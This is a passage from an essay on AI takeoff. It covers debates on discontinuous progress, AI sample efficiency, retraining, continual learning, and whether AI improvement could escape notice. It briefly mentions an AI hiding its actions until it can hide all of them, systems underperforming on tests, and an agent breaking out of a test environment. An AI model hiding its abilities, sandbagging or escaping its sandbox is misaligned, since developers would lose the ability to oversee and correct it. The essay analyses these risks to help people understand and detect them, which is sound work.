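AI research in 2026 fits his prediction so far. Claude does some of Anthropic's research, which makes it the kind of partial, imperfect self-improver he expected to come first. This doesn't rule out a later jump, or one from a quite different kind of system.

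Yudkowsky's main objection is that a weaker version nearly always exists in some sense but often makes no difference. In a discussion of Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. AlphaGo added only a little to earlier technology, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He thinks people wrongly assume that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology should have at least 10 per cent of the effect.

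Some of Yudkowsky's examples concern an AI's effects on the world more than its ability. He argues that regulators could keep a capable AI from driving cars, and that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of its actions would wait until it could hide them all. Both would hide progress from the public, and the second might also hide it from developers, but neither would mean that the search had skipped the weaker systems.

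How much warning the reactor gave depended on what people measured. Its power output gave little, but Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers to the pile, and their theory of chain reactions let them predict which layer would start the reaction. AI developers have no comparable theory of general intelligence, which makes the AI case in Yudkowsky's comparison more worrying than the reactor was.

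Shah, who expects gradual progress, agrees that some measures will jump. He thinks people can learn so many tasks because of a few underlying abilities, such as absorbing culture, and that almost every task requires these abilities at close to the human level. If so, the number of tasks at which AI beats people could rise sharply as AI passed the human level in these abilities, even though the abilities had improved steadily.

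### Chimpanzees and humans

Evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence, and at first sight it got there in a jump. Chimpanzees and humans separated only a few million years ago, a short time for evolution, and their brains are built on much the same plan, though the human brain is about three times as large. Yet humans have been to the Moon, and Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have not made even partial progress towards getting there. If a modest change to a brain can add so much ability, a search for AI designs might find a similar jump.

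Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees mainly for technological ability. In a passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes, he accepts that the comparison would count against him if evolution had done so. But a chimpanzee's success depends on other things, so there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science or at passing on knowledge, and evolution would have selected for them only weakly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should find such changes gradually instead of all at once.

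Yudkowsky thinks this explains away too much. He and Christiano agree that evolution was selecting for something different. But natural selection, adding only a few genes at a time, turned a brain suited to chimpanzee life into one that could also handle nuclear physics, even though early humans needed it for chipping flint and outwitting one another. He infers that some small changes to a design must add ability in many fields at once, and that an AI search might find one too.

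Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, examined whether evolution had really missed something simple. In his view, chimpanzees have fairly good memory, abstraction and social skills, but lack the cultural skills of language, imitation and teaching. He gave a 45 per cent chance to the explanation that favours Christiano, which is that these skills would have been useful all along but were hard for evolution to select for. Language, for example, is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear.

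He gave a 40 per cent chance that culture is of little use until a species has other skills, and a 15 per cent chance that cultural skills are too complicated to evolve without them. Either would mean that abilities can rise abruptly once the groundwork is in place. For example, if each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes on about nine times before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes on about nineteen times, so a small improvement in copying roughly doubles how long knowledge lasts. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species could pass on might still grow gradually.

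Ngo also doubted that AI researchers would do much better than evolution at noticing simple improvements. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI. A commenter noted that if Christiano needs both to be true, there is an 85 per cent chance he is wrong. Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because he wasn't sure the whole comparison was the right thing to argue about.

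Shah thought Ngo had misread the argument as a claim that evolution is stupid. A person who studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra will pick it up quickly, so a graph of their algebra skill would show a jump, but only because algebra was never the goal. Shah expected gradual progress even from developers no cleverer than evolution, provided they kept choosing whichever AI was most useful. He also thought that if people bred monkeys for progress towards technological civilisation, the monkeys would improve much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards disagreeing.

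Shah's reply is persuasive for research agents, which keep a design because it scores better on something people want, but much less so for open-ended search. Clune's proposed algorithm would keep variants because they were new, or because they succeeded in worlds the algorithm had invented, whether or not they were useful. A creature in such a world might be as useless to its developers as a chimpanzee is to an engineer, yet be only a few changes away from a general learner. The more closely a search imitates evolution, the less reason Christiano's reply gives to doubt that the search would make a jump like evolution's apparent one.

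### Culture and lost learning

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, also thinks the human case is a poor guide to AI, but for a different reason. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry anything forward. Pope argues that brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and that human progress accelerated when culture let people keep some of what each generation learned.

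He roughly estimates how much was being lost. A brain that changes itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion changes in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches their descendants, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

To get the same effect in AI, developers would have to put billions of times as much effort into the inner learners as into the outer search, and then delete each learner before the search took its next step. Instead, developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI speeds up AI research or improves its own training data, but human evolution would then be no evidence of how it would go.

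Pope's explanation makes the human acceleration much less mysterious, but some automated searches resemble the process he describes. DiscoRL, like meta-learning in general, keeps the learning rule and discards what the agents learned while training with it. The imbalance is far smaller than a billion to one, but such a search could still speed up sharply if someone changed it to let agents pass on their knowledge, or if the agents found a way to do so themselves.

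Some open-ended searches preserve what their agents learn. POET, Clune's obstacle-course system, copies trained networks from one course to another. The architecture agents that Liu's team ran on GPT-6 Astra read a shared record of one another's experiments, so they already have a kind of culture. Engineers can check the code to see what carries over between generations, so this source of surprise is easier to look for than an unknown threshold in intelligence.

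### What would make a jump likely

Replacing people with machines does not by itself make a jump likely. In the newsletter thread, Shah argued that automation would cause one only if the machine were far better than the people it replaced and the gain came as soon as it took over. Otherwise, the automated process becomes standard and later improvements continue from there. Developers have used automated searches for years, with mostly modest gains.

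A large increase in scale is more dangerous, particularly in a new range of designs. Under the heavy-tailed model, a laboratory that tripled its budget at each step and tested the results before continuing would see an average gain of about 1.7 times per step. A thousandfold increase in a single step would give an average gain of about 32 times. Shah is probably right that a laboratory working by trial and error would not skip the intermediate steps. But a laboratory that believed it was in a race might skip them, or start the larger run before anyone had properly examined the smaller one.

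An overlooked idea could cause a jump at any budget. Ngo points out that if good ideas help more when more computing power is available, a late discovery produces a bigger jump than an early one. The Transformer seems to be such an idea, since its advantage over older networks grew with computing power. Developers had it from 2017 and benefited from it over several years. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, most of the gain could have arrived within months. The data centres that companies are building now would make a similar overlooked idea have a larger effect when it was found.

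Jumps are also likely where several parts must work together before any of them helps, as in a nuclear weapon. Blind search is poor at finding such designs, for the reason Shah gave about fragility. People can find them because they can work out on paper that a combination should succeed before any part of it works. A research agent that reasons well enough could do the same. Shah remarked that deeper understanding makes discontinuities more likely, citing nuclear weapons. This kind of jump is therefore a greater risk with human scientists and such agents than with the undirected evolution Clune described.

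## How fast an AI learns compared with a person

A general learner might know almost nothing about the world when a search first finds it. The argument's fourth premise is that it would then learn too fast for anyone to respond. Learning fast could mean needing little data, calendar time or computation, or it could mean that what one copy learns soon reaches all the others. Current AI models need far more data than a person does, but they finish their main training in months, and a company can copy the trained model as often as it likes.

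| | A person | A current AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | About 100 million words by age 12, plus everything seen, heard and touched | 15 to 40 trillion tokens for recent open models |
| Calendar time | About 20 years to adulthood | About three months for a leading model's training run |
| Computation | One brain, whose workload nobody knows how to measure | About 2 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-4 |
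| Passing on what it learned | Slowly, through talk, writing and practice | Quickly, by copying the weights, though merging what separate copies learn is harder |

### Words in childhood and tokens in training

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that children receive 10 million to 100 million words during early development, while a modern language model receives one to ten trillion. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses 100 million words as the total an English-speaking child hears by about age 12. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who encounters 2,000 words an hour has encountered about 200 million by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. By his figures, the models train on at least 50,000 times as much language as a person encounters, and possibly close to a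 million times as much.

Language models do poorly when trained on the speech a child hears. Feng and colleagues trained small models on 2.8 million tokens of speech recorded in the homes of 20 families. One model picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it did no better than guessing on basic knowledge of the world.

The comparison is partly unfair to AI. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) points out that children get sights, sounds and touch along with words. It estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as 40 trillion tokens of text contain. Byrnes replied in the comments that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that the volume of sensory data matters little.

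People also bring earlier learning to each new task. When researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and platforms in a simple video game, players took more than 20 minutes to finish it instead of under two. A teenager can learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered about 200 million miles, but the teenager has already had 16 years of practice with moving objects. Byrnes accepts this, but says no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo did. The post's author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving, which is still far more than a teenager gets.

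Another possible explanation is size. The brain has far more connections than any known AI model has weights, and larger networks learn more from each example. A standard formula for a language model's prediction error *L* is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other values from experiments. When developers divide their computing power well between size and data, the last two terms are roughly equal. An infinitely large network would remove the middle term, so the last one could double without raising the error. With β at about 0.28, that would cut the data needed by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. Patel puts the saving at around ten. Unless the formula fails for very large networks, size explains only a small part of the gap.

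### Spending computation to save data

Developers have had little reason to limit how much text they use while they could still collect more, but experiments suggest they could train models with less. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text, although the gains from further repetition shrink quickly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers limited themselves to 200 million tokens, about as many as Patel's adult has encountered. They repeated the data, used larger networks, combined several of them, and penalised large weights much more heavily than usual. Together, these steps produced results that the baseline method would need 5.17 times as much data to match.

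The savings are larger in games. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* describes EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of how the game works, plans with it, and studies old moves again as it improves. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games. But it scored 100 points on a detective game that requires long exploration, while a person scores about 70,000.

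Byrnes thinks such tricks are irrelevant when comparing machines with brains. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still care about that number even if all but a hundred had taken place "in its head". A person replaying a memory also takes in nothing new. For takeoff, though, the distinction between real and imagined practice matters a lot, because a company with a large data centre can supply imagined practice far more easily than real experience.

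The StarCraft program AlphaStar shows that an AI can need far more data than a person and still finish learning sooner. It learned from about 18 years of human games and then from roughly 13,300 years of play against versions of itself, whereas a person can become competitive in less than a year of play. The self-play took only 44 days because it ran on many machines at a combined speed of about 110,000 times real time.

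An AI can make up for needing more trials than a person only where experience is easy to generate. Suppose a robot needs 10,000 trials to master a task and each trial takes a day. If the trials are independent, 10,000 robots could finish in a day and share the results. If each trial depends on the last, the task takes about 27 years however many robots there are. In that case, a learner that needed only 20 trials would finish in 20 days.

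Copying a trained AI also makes inefficient learning affordable. Patel notes that it would make no sense to train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. An AI company can train a system this way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. An AI can therefore become dangerous at programming without a child's data efficiency, but it might need nearly that efficiency to master work that nobody can simulate.

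### Byrnes's argument from the length of training runs

Slow learning would hold back an automated search, because the search has to test how well each candidate learns before it can choose between them. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes asks how a search could do this if every candidate had to build an understanding of the world, and works through five cases.

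In Case 1, the system can understand new things only while the outer algorithm keeps editing it. Human learning works this way, since the brain changes continually as a person thinks. Byrnes considers this a very plausible form for general AI, but people would write the learning algorithm, so no search would be needed to discover it.

In Case 2, the closest to evolution, the search trains each candidate from scratch until it is competent, edits the design, and starts again. In 2021 Byrnes expected each run to take at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year, because children take many years to understand the world and early versions of a general AI would barely work. He thought programmers would examine every result, work out what had gone wrong and run small tests, rather than wait decades while the search made one tiny edit after another. A search with so few runs would also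 get only "dozens of bits" of information, which is enough to tune a human design but not to invent one. AlphaStar's training, by contrast, drew on many gigabytes.

In Case 3, developers avoid starting over by carrying knowledge from one version to the next. Byrnes finds this plausible too, but thinks it would require people to design a separate store of knowledge that every version could read. They would then be designing a large part of the system in advance, and the search would adjust the rest. He says the same of Case 4, in which people build the starting knowledge themselves.

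In Case 5, the outer algorithm produces a system that starts out knowing a great deal and can keep learning by itself. Byrnes saw two obstacles. A system that already knows what is in a biology textbook gains nothing from getting better at learning from textbooks, so training would have trouble rewarding both knowledge and the ability to learn. The developers would also have to solve open-ended learning twice, once in the algorithm they write and once in the algorithm it produces. Byrnes called this case "probably the weakest link" in his argument, and thought GPT-3 already partly fit it.

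Cases 3 and 5 look more plausible now than they did in 2021. A new language model can learn from text that an older one produced, even if their internal layouts are quite different. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that AI companies routinely train smaller models on the output of their largest ones. A search could therefore change much of the learner's design without losing everything earlier versions had learned, and nobody would have to build the special store Byrnes had in mind. Models can also learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example, as Case 5 requires, although they usually lose what they learn this way when the session ends.

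Case 2 remains a strong argument against searches that start over with each candidate. DiscoRL, which discovered a learning rule, avoided the problem only because its agents had simple games to learn. A search for something that learns as broadly as a child would face the problem unless each candidate learned quickly.

### Two weeks from random weights to adulthood

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guessed that a brain-like AI would take "maybe a couple weeks" to go from random weights to the level of a human adult. At that speed, a search could test many more candidates, which weakens his earlier argument, although he still expected people to find the algorithm.

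Byrnes's main reason is that he expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². A single gaming card might need many months for that, but Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. Ten H100s running at full speed for two weeks would perform about 10²² calculations, so his guesses roughly agree.

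He also assumes that the AI would learn more than 100 times as fast as a person, because chips can run each step faster, many copies can gather experience in parallel, and people spend much of their youth on things that engineers would leave out of the AI's training. A hundredfold speed-up would turn 20 years into 73 days, so his figure of two weeks requires a speed-up of about 520 times. The figure also relies on his view of how the brain works, which he does not defend in the post. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* argues that training such a system would probably need at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer graphics card offers, because most known ways of learning from less data use more computation. Both estimates are guesses, because nobody has built such a system.

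### What a search could learn in a year

The difference between 20 years and two weeks has a large effect on what a search can do. Suppose a search trains 1,000 candidates in parallel, keeps the best, and makes 1,000 variants of it for the next generation. Choosing one candidate out of 1,000 gives it

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

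| Learning speed | Time per generation | Generations per year | Bits per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 20 years | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 times human | 73 days | 5 | 50 |
| About 520 times human | 2 weeks | 26 | 260 |

With 260 bits, a search could choose the right value for 78 settings that have ten options each. That would help improve a learning algorithm people had already designed, but would contribute little to inventing one. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* suggests that the code to train a general AI might fit in a few hundred lines. If the code has 300 lines of 40 characters, and each character carries only one bit because code is predictable, the program contains 12,000 bits. Selection would take 46 years to supply them at the fastest rate in the table, and longer if luck affected the scores.

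Training more candidates at once would barely help. Going from a thousand candidates to a million takes a thousand times the computing power but only doubles the information per generation, from 10 bits to 20. Halving the learning time also doubles the information per year, and it needs no extra computation if the learner becomes twice as efficient.

But an experiment reveals much more than which candidate won. A full ranking of 1,000 candidates contains up to about 8,500 bits, and a record of each one's mistakes contains far more. A research agent can read those records, form an idea of what went wrong and change several things at once. It also starts with knowledge from the scientific literature, so it doesn't have to get all the information in a design from its own experiments.

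Liu's linear-attention agents, for example, trained 63 candidates, and picking the best of 63 gives only 6 bits of information. The agents found the winning design by responding to a specific weakness in an earlier one. Fast learning would therefore make research agents much more productive, but blind selection would still be slow even with a learner that matured in two weeks.

Faster generations would also be harder for people to monitor. They would have two weeks to study each generation instead of the 20 years they would have at human speed. The search would produce 26,000 candidates a year, or about 70 a day. A laboratory might examine each year's 26 winners carefully, but it would have to rely on automated tests for nearly all the others.

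### Retraining from scratch

A new algorithm, however good, improves AI only once someone trains a model with it, and training a leading model takes about three months. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines how much this delay would matter. A *software intelligence explosion* is accelerating AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone, with the amount of hardware fixed.

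The analysis starts by assuming that progress would accelerate if retraining took no time. In that case, Forethought's central estimate is that the efficiency of AI software would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. When retraining takes time, doubling the pace also requires training runs to take half as long. Developers can achieve that with a sixth doubling of efficiency, which they use to train an equally capable model in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes six efficiency doublings instead of five, or about 20 per cent longer.

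Retraining delays the explosion much more if full automation of AI research arrives suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. In a simple spreadsheet model with typical assumptions, the explosion takes about 5 months without retraining, 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if developers have already cut runs to 30 days. These figures measure the time until software efficiency becomes infinite, which is impossible, so the differences between them are more informative than the figures themselves. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely with three-month runs.

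The spreadsheet leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better tools or ways to run the same model faster. These could make the early stages faster than the spreadsheet's estimates. Still, a takeoff within days looks very hard with systems that take three months to train. Byrnes's two-week learner would remove most of this obstacle, so his estimate of training time matters nearly as much to the speed of takeoff as his claim that little research would remain.

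### Scarce data and slow experiments

Data could slow learning even if training were quick, because practice on long tasks gives little feedback for the effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a million tokens as a reasonable guess for what a model writes in one attempt at a task that takes a person about an hour and a half. If the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded, the model gets at most one bit of information from those million tokens, whereas ordinary training on text gives it feedback at every token.

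In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects data shortages to slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. Models understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists, so its successors may understand the new method less well than the old one. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Progress also slows when models surpass the best human experts, because developers can then no longer improve the training data by hiring better experts.

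Forethought thinks AI researchers would find a learning algorithm as data-efficient as a person's. An AI using it could learn ordinary jobs from modest amounts of experience. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have over 300 years of experience per job. Forethought also argues that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. For example, AlphaZero's learning algorithm worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go.

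Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that much of the data AI would need does not exist yet. Running a chip factory or judging which experiment is worth doing involves knowledge that people have never written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he expects the first months of recordings to be inadequate and later attempts to take time too. Such delays could stretch a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, said the company depends on a few human experts and that hurrying the work would "just produce slop".

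A weak point in Forethought's case is that AI systems that still learn inefficiently would have to discover the efficient algorithm. Human learning shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that a machine would find it quickly. Reed's case is strongest where learning is limited by how long real-world processes take. If it takes 60 years to see whether a drug slows ageing, even a brilliant learner has to wait, unless it finds an earlier sign that the drug works.

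However, an AI wouldn't have to be good at everything to advance faster than people could respond. It can practise programming and breaking into computers almost entirely in software, as fast as the hardware allows. Slow learning in medicine or manufacturing would delay the benefits of AI, and perhaps its ability to manage without people, but not necessarily the point at which developers lost control of it.

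### Learning after release

Byrnes's two-week figure is only the time to reach adult level, and he expects such an AI to keep learning afterwards, as people do. Most of today's models have fixed weights after release. Researchers call the alternative *continual learning*, and its classic problem is that a network tends to lose old knowledge when training changes its weights to store something new.

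*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a small language model remembers earlier facts as it learns new ones. The researchers used invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. They trained the model on 20 facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first 19. It answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when the training data repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46 per cent when the data contained 24 varied examples per fact. The original model, given the relevant fact in its prompt, answered 91 per cent correctly, though under more lenient marking.

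Varied training on the *later* facts preserved the old ones. An early fact survived about equally well whether the model had first learned it from repetition or from varied examples. Even so, a system that can no longer use more than half of 19 facts after such a short course falls far short of a person who learns throughout a career. The result also counts against the simple idea that a million copies could each learn something different and merge it into one set of weights. If one copy's updates interfere with one another, updates from a million copies probably would too.

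Other researchers are trying to get around the problem. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that learns from feedback while in use and keeps revisiting stored experiences. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports a method that lets a robot adjust its model of the world while planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and finds that much of the learning is moving outside the weights. An agent may keep notes from earlier sessions, save programs it has written as reusable skills, and revise its own working instructions. These are much easier to share than changes to weights, because another copy can read the file. But they help only if the agent finds the right note and understands it, so they may not replace the deeper learning Byrnes has in mind.

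### Tests of a system that keeps learning

A safety test measures what a system can do at the time. If the system's weights never change, the result stays fairly informative, although better tools or instructions may still bring out more ability. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes warns that a system that learns continuously might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. The result could then become outdated even if the system deceived no one.

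The faster an AI learns, the sooner its test results go out of date. If a laboratory spends a week testing a frozen copy while the original keeps learning at 100 times human speed, the original gains nearly two years' worth of human learning during the test. At the speed implied by Byrnes's two weeks, it gains ten years' worth.

Continued learning can also undo behaviour that the developers had checked. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark in which training a model on a series of new tasks weakened both its safety training and its general ability. A model may also retain knowledge that it fails to show on a test. In O'Neill's experiment, training on a fact raised the probability that the model gave to a statement of it. The model sometimes failed every question about a fact, but in those cases it typically still kept 69 per cent of that increase. Later training might make such knowledge usable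 again more easily than the test result suggests.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this problem "loss of certification" and considers it a bigger drawback of learning in use than the computing time. Safety reviews and benchmark results apply to one particular set of weights, so after an update they describe a system that is no longer running. Developers could freeze the weights and test again before each update. They could also test how quickly a system masters unfamiliar material, which would give some idea of what it might be able to do in a month. But an agent that keeps its own notes and skills would still learn with frozen weights, so developers would have to test it together with its memory and repeat the tests as the memory grew.

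## Whether an AI could improve without its developers noticing

If a search has to pass through weaker systems before it reaches a general learner, those systems serve as a warning only if somebody recognises them as precursors. The argument's fifth premise is that gradual improvement can go unnoticed. Each step might be too small to distinguish from random error in a test, the tests might not measure what is improving, or people might have stopped reviewing most of the work. A system might also perform below its real ability, so that even a well-designed test would underestimate it.

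The public can miss an improvement that the developers know about, because a company may keep its progress secret. Such secrecy would leave governments unprepared, but it wouldn't mean that an AI had improved without its developers noticing.

### Steps smaller than the error in a test

Suppose a system answers 20 per cent of the questions on a 500-question test correctly. Some of that is luck, because a different 500 questions would have suited it slightly better or worse. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary for this reason, is

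$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points.

Now suppose that each change to the system raises its score by 0.5 per cent of the current value. The first change adds 0.1 point, which is half a question. If a developer gives the old and new versions 500 fresh questions each, the better version comes out ahead only about 52 per cent of the time. To detect the difference reliably, the developer would need more than a million questions. But the gains compound, and after 200 changes the score is

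$$0.20 \times 1.005^{200} \approx 0.54.$$

| Changes so far | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 50 | 25.7% | 0.13 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 32.9% | 0.16 points | 12.9 points |
| 200 | 54.2% | 0.27 points | 34.2 points |

A developer who only compares each version with the one before could conclude 200 times in a row that nothing had changed. If they tested each version against the original instead, they would probably notice the improvement by version 50, and by version 200 it would be unmistakable.

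It is easy to keep the original system and test new versions against it, so a competent laboratory should catch this kind of gradual improvement if it has time. At one change a week, the laboratory has most of a year before version 50. At a hundred changes a day, it would reach version 200 in two days, and a monthly test would come much too late.

The example leaves out how the search finds the good changes. If the test is too coarse to show developers which changes help, it is also too coarse to guide the search. Suppose half the changes help by 0.5 per cent and the other half do equal harm, and the search keeps whichever version scores higher on 500 fresh questions. It will keep helpful changes only slightly more often than harmful ones, and will need roughly 9,000 trials to reach 54 per cent, about five times as many as ASI-Arch ran. A finer measure, such as the error in predicting millions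 of words, would speed up the search, but developers could read that measure too.

Undetected improvements are more plausible with research agents, because they choose changes by reasoning about what will help. If the reasoning is good, most changes help, and the gains add up even though no single experiment confirms them.

Real measures of AI ability also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its index, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Before the latest models, scores rose by about 15.5 points a year, so that range covers about five months of progress at that pace. A change in pace takes even longer to establish. Epoch AI dates the recent acceleration to April 2024 in an analysis that includes a model released 19 months later.

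Bigger jumps are easier to notice. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* interprets Anthropic's published graph as showing a gain of about 8 points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, whereas a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's trend estimates also showed the jump, but the estimated speedup depended heavily on when the company dated the change. The pace had more than quadrupled if the change was dated to the release of Opus 4.6, but had not quite doubled if it was dated one model earlier.

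### Tests that run out or ask the wrong thing

A test registers little further improvement once systems score near the maximum. A system that goes from 98 to 99 per cent has halved its mistakes, but its score has risen by only one point. Anthropic reports that AI systems' success on one benchmark of reproducing research results rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later.

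METR's best-known measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, has a similar problem. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. A few days before the model's release, the journalist Timothy Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

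A test that still looks informative but misses an important ability is a bigger problem for developers than one that has visibly become too easy to measure further progress. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a set of arithmetic word problems to one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. It solved 18 per cent of them when it had to answer directly, and 79 per cent when the researchers added the words "Let's think step by step". The model was the same both times, so it already had an ability that the ordinary way of asking had failed to show.

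Developers are especially likely to miss an AI's improvement during the open-ended search Clune proposes, because he wants to run it without any measure of general intelligence. The agents might become much faster at learning new skills while their developers measured only how well they crossed obstacle courses.

Developers might measure the right thing and still misread it. Fermi's team knew the point at which its reactor would sustain a chain reaction. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI developers don't know where any comparable threshold lies, so they could record every increase accurately and see no reason for alarm.

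Tests can also make AI look better than it is. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the organisation had tried six models on its own day-to-day tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index. A laboratory that trusted benchmarks would have overestimated these models, so worn-out or badly chosen tests make hidden progress harder to rule out but are not evidence of it.

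### Work that people no longer read

Researchers learn a good deal about their systems by doing the work, though this source of knowledge is shrinking. An engineer who writes a training program and reads its output, for example, may notice something odd that no test was designed to detect.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). This share is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Oversight, though, depends on how much of the code somebody reads.

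Accounts from inside the companies conflict. In July 2026, Schlak reported that Anthropic's developers still had to check AI-written code line by line, because too much of it didn't work. But Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, says Anthropic has reached a stage where agents do the work and people step in only for exceptions. At OpenAI, the researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A pseudonymous colleague said people were still reading the code about one generation of models earlier. These are remarks by individuals, and practice probably differs between teams, but together they suggest that people are checking less of the code.

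Bodkin and colleagues looked for firmer evidence in more than 2,000 public code repositories from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code by the end. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent on other changes.

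These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code. They aren't making less effort, but there is now more code than they can keep up with. People formally reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of the changes from accounts that submit in bulk with automated tools, compared with about half in 2024.

The evidence has limits. Comments also became rarer on changes with no sign of AI, although some of those probably involved AI that left no trace. The share of ordinary changes that received any review stayed at around 80 per cent. When Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight, the gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes disappeared. Companies may also check their most valuable code more carefully than public projects do.

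People may also be getting worse at reviewing. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not much faster on average.

Developers who don't read a new model's code can still detect an improvement by testing the finished model, but they lose the chance to notice something they had not thought to test. Even conspicuous behaviour can go unnoticed for a while. OpenAI took several days to discover the July 2026 incident in which its agent broke out of a test environment.

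### Progress behind closed doors

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about what happens when a company uses its most advanced systems internally before releasing them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. A company could put such a model to work on AI research straight away. In one worked example, automation lets a company make a year of algorithmic progress in six months. The improved model could then speed up the next round, with no incident outside the company to show that anything unusual was happening.

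As research speeds up, the same delay before release leaves outsiders further behind. If they always see models six months late, and research moves at its normal pace, they miss six months of progress. At twice that pace, they miss progress that would normally take a year, and at ten times the pace, five years. The public's knowledge could become badly out of date even if companies became no more secretive.

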